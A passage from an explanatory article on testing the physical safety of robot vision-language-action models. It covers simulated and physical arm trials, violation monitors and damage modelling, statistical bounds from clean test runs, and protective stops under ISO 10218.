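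Adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not help on every task. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 8, 20, 32 and 40 demonstrations per task. Success on Clutter rose from 64 to 80 per cent. On Cabinet, the violation rate among active runs was 35, 32, 42 and 30 per cent respectively, and almost no runs succeeded safely, however many demonstrations were used. All the demonstrations showed the task going well, so they included few examples of recovering from a near miss.

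Stating the safety rule in the instruction also had mixed effects. π0.5 was trained and tested with no rule, with the rule in English and with the rule as an LTLf formula. On the Jar tasks, the share of active runs without a violation rose from 61 per cent with no rule to 74 per cent with the English rule and 69 per cent with the formula. On the Stack tasks, it fell from 70 per cent with no rule to 62 per cent with the English rule and 63 per cent with the formula.

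The four variants mainly reduced success. Changing the room, for example, cut π0.5's safe successes from 29.8 to 21.8 per cent, and rewording the instruction cut SmolVLA's from 7.5 to 0.5 per cent. Averaged over all variants, the violation rate among active runs stayed within 4 percentage points of the original for every fine-tuned model.

### The trials on a physical arm

Peng and colleagues then ran the three strongest fine-tuned models on a physical Franka arm, with one Clutter scene and one Cabinet scene that approximately matched simulated ones. They shortened the Cabinet task so that it ended once the drawer was open and its path clear. Each model had 30 runs in the original scene and 30 in a changed one, half with a recoloured object and half with the objects moved. This makes 360 physical runs, which they compared with 360 simulated runs of the same tasks. Each number below is out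 of 30:

| Scene | Model | Safe successes, simulated | Safe successes, physical | Violations, simulated | Violations, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | π0.5 | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| | π0 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | GR00T | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | π0.5 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| | π0 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| | GR00T | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Cabinet, original | π0.5 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
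| | π0 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| | GR00T | 1 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | π0.5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| | π0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| | GR00T | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

In all four settings, the simulator ranked the three models by safe successes in the same order as the physical trials, and the correlation across the twelve model-setting pairs was 0.88. For violations the correlation was only 0.09, so the simulated rate gave practically no information about the physical one. In the Clutter setting, the models broke no rules in 180 simulated runs but broke at least one in 57 of 180 physical runs.

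Some of this gap may come from the scoring. The monitors need the simulator's exact state, so an operator judged the physical runs by eye. A person may count an object as toppled at a smaller tilt than the monitors do. But scoring alone does not easily explain why π0.5's violations rose from 0 to 17 when the physical scene changed, unless the operator's standards also changed. The trials do not separate the effects of perception, contact and differences between the scenes.

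GR00T's last row is hard to interpret for another reason. GR00T's physical violations fell from 21 to 4 when the Cabinet scene changed, but it completed the task in only 3 of 30 runs. The physical arm may have been inactive, but Peng and colleagues do not report how often it touched anything.

### Repeated violations and accumulated damage

A monitor in a trap state stays there, so it cannot tell a robot that slipped once from one that kept slipping. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, reset the monitor after the robot recovers. One of their ten rule templates is

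G (grasped ⇒ (stable U released))

which means that a grasp has to stay stable until the robot lets go. When a grasp becomes unstable, the monitor records a violation, waits for a recovery condition and starts again.

They then divide the number of violations by the number of occasions on which the rule applied. A robot that loses 5 objects in 50 grasps has more violations than one that loses 1 in 2, but its rate per grasp is lower, at 10 per cent compared with 50. This rate corrects for inactivity more finely than a single label for the whole run. An occasion counts only after the robot has met or broken the requirement, so a stable grasp cut off by the end of a run adds nothing to either number.

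Huang and colleagues also attach the rules to properties, such as "fragile" and "raw", rather than to particular objects. Their catalogue covers 262 kinds of objects and fixtures with 60 properties. A rule against touching clean items after raw food therefore applies to every raw food in the catalogue, which is the kind of reuse a knowledge base is meant to provide. They tested seven models on 90 simulated tasks and found that a higher success rate did not always mean safer behaviour. Different models also tended to break different kinds of rule.

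Neither benchmark measures whether an object is damaged when it stays upright and in place. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, add this to the simulator. Every object and every part of the robot starts with a "health" of 100, which falls with harmful force, heat or liquid. For force, the loss in one step is

damage = Λ × max(αF₁ + βF₂ − E, 0)

F₁ is the contact force along the direction in which the part is accelerating, which is large in an impact. F₂ is the remaining contact force, which is large when something squeezes the part without moving it. The weights α and β represent how sensitive the object is to each force, E is the load it can bear, and Λ sets how fast damage builds up above that load.

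Suppose an egg can bear a load of 10, Λ is 2 and the gripper applies a load of 13. The egg loses 6 points of health at each step, so ten steps reduce its health from 100 to 40. The robustness of "load below 10" is −3 whether the squeeze lasts one step or ten. A designer can still write the safety requirement as an invariant, such as G (health > 95), because health is part of the state. But someone has to set the limits for each object by hand, and Balaji and colleagues say that their formulas only approximate real damage.

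Nvidia's GR00T, without fine-tuning, opened a simulated microwave door in 92 per cent of runs, but did so without damage in only 4 per cent. For turning on a stove, the figures were 88 and 8 per cent. Balaji and colleagues also trained controllers to put a cereal box on a shelf and to pour water, and ran them on a physical Franka arm, with ten runs of each task per method. The controller trained on ordinary demonstrations behaved unsafely in 75 per cent of its 20 runs, for example by spilling water on a laptop. The controller trained only on demonstrations in which no object lost more than 5 points of health behaved unsafely in 15 per cent, with about the same task success. The controllers received the objects' positions directly, so these runs did not test whether a robot could find fragile objects with a camera.

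### What a clean test shows

Suppose each run has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean test unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true violation rate were at or above this bound, at most one in twenty such tests would show no violations. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n.

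| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the UR5e arm's simulated runs. Showing a violation rate below 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 runs without a violation, or about 4,700 runs if one violation occurs. Peng and colleagues' main simulations took less than four minutes of computing time per run on one graphics processor, so 2,995 runs would take about 190 hours, or less than a day on ten processors. One physical arm would need about 250 hours at five minutes per run, including the time for someone to put the objects back.

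The bound applies only to the conditions from which the runs came, because p can change when the conditions do. In Peng and colleagues' physical Clutter trials, π0.5 had no violations in 30 runs in the original scene, which gives an upper bound of 9.5 per cent. When they recoloured the target or moved the objects, it had 17 violations in 30 runs, or 57 per cent.

Retraining the controller also changes p, so an updated controller needs a new test. Worn gripper pads or a different camera can change p too. Even if nothing changes, 30 runs in one kitchen count as only one sample of kitchens. If half of all kitchens have a reflective grill that the camera cannot locate, a tester who happens to choose a kitchen without one will miss the resulting violations, however many runs there are. To support a claim about kitchens in general, the tester has to sample different kitchens at random.

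The same requirement excludes falsification runs. Falsification searches for starting conditions where the margin is small, so its failure rate may be far above that of ordinary use. Even if the search finds no failures, the formula doesn't apply, because each run depended on the results of earlier ones. Engineers therefore need to do both kinds of test and keep the random runs separate from the search.

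### What a physical arm adds

On hardware, the monitor can be wrong. Suppose the gripper is 4.5 cm from the grill, but the camera measures 5.5 cm. A monitor that uses this camera reports no violation of the 5 cm rule. If the controller uses the same camera, the same error causes the violation and hides it from the monitor. A separate sensor, such as a motion-capture system, makes this less likely, although it also has errors.

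Delay matters more on hardware than in a simulator, which can pause while the model computes its next action. Peng and colleagues' models carried out eight actions before processing a new image, at 20 actions a second, so the arm could not respond to anything new for 0.4 seconds. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers 20 cm in that time. A simulated test reveals little about this problem if objects move only when the robot touches them.

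Tracking error is easier to check because the arm can record both its commanded and measured joint positions. The monitor should read the measured positions. The published results of the physical cooking trials include no comparison of measured and commanded positions.

Contact is difficult to reproduce even in a simulator. Peng and colleagues started two simulated runs from the same state and random seed. Small differences in rendering changed 39 per cent of the pixels in the first overview image, and contact between the objects amplified the effect until the two runs had different lengths, though both succeeded. On a physical robot, friction, soft materials and the exact position of each finger also differ from the simulator's values, so the same commands may hold a cup in one setting and tip it over in the other.

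### Protective stops and the 2025 safety standard

A robot needs more than a good test record before it is allowed to work next to people. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* lists ISO 10218 among the standards that govern the physical safety of robots. The current edition, from 2025, covers industrial robots in two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete installation, including the gripper and whatever it holds.

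The standard requires both an emergency stop that a person presses and a protective stop that a safety device, such as a laser scanner, can trigger. Where people and a moving robot share a space without a fence, an installation can meet the standard by monitoring speed and separation. The robot must then stop before a person can reach it, so the distance it must keep depends on its speed. Alternatively, the installation can permit contact but limit the force and pressure.

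The required distance has to cover how far the person and the robot can both move before the robot is at rest. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 0.5 m/s. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds:

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The arm covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m before braking and 0.5 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.075 m while braking.

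The total is about 0.77 m, plus an allowance for measurement errors. If the robot had to wait up to 0.4 seconds longer for a vision-language-action model to process its next image before stopping, the distance would grow to about 1.6 m.

The standard treats the stop as a safety function that includes the sensor, computer, wiring and brakes. The manufacturer also has to show that this whole chain is reliable enough and responds safely to faults. A control barrier function or shield running on an ordinary computer doesn't provide that evidence, even if its mathematics is correct. The proof assumes that the software runs on time and receives valid measurements, so it doesn't cover a frozen computer or a disconnected camera. A test of 2,995 clean runs doesn't cover these faults either, unless they occurred during the test.

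For this reason, engineers normally put the protective stop in separate safety-rated hardware that can stop the robot regardless of what the learned controller does. The approved stopping manoeuvres described earlier can run in a layer above this hardware and make emergency interruptions less frequent. The hardware stop protects people from the moving arm, but it has no information about lids, spills or sausages, so the task's other invariants still depend on the software.
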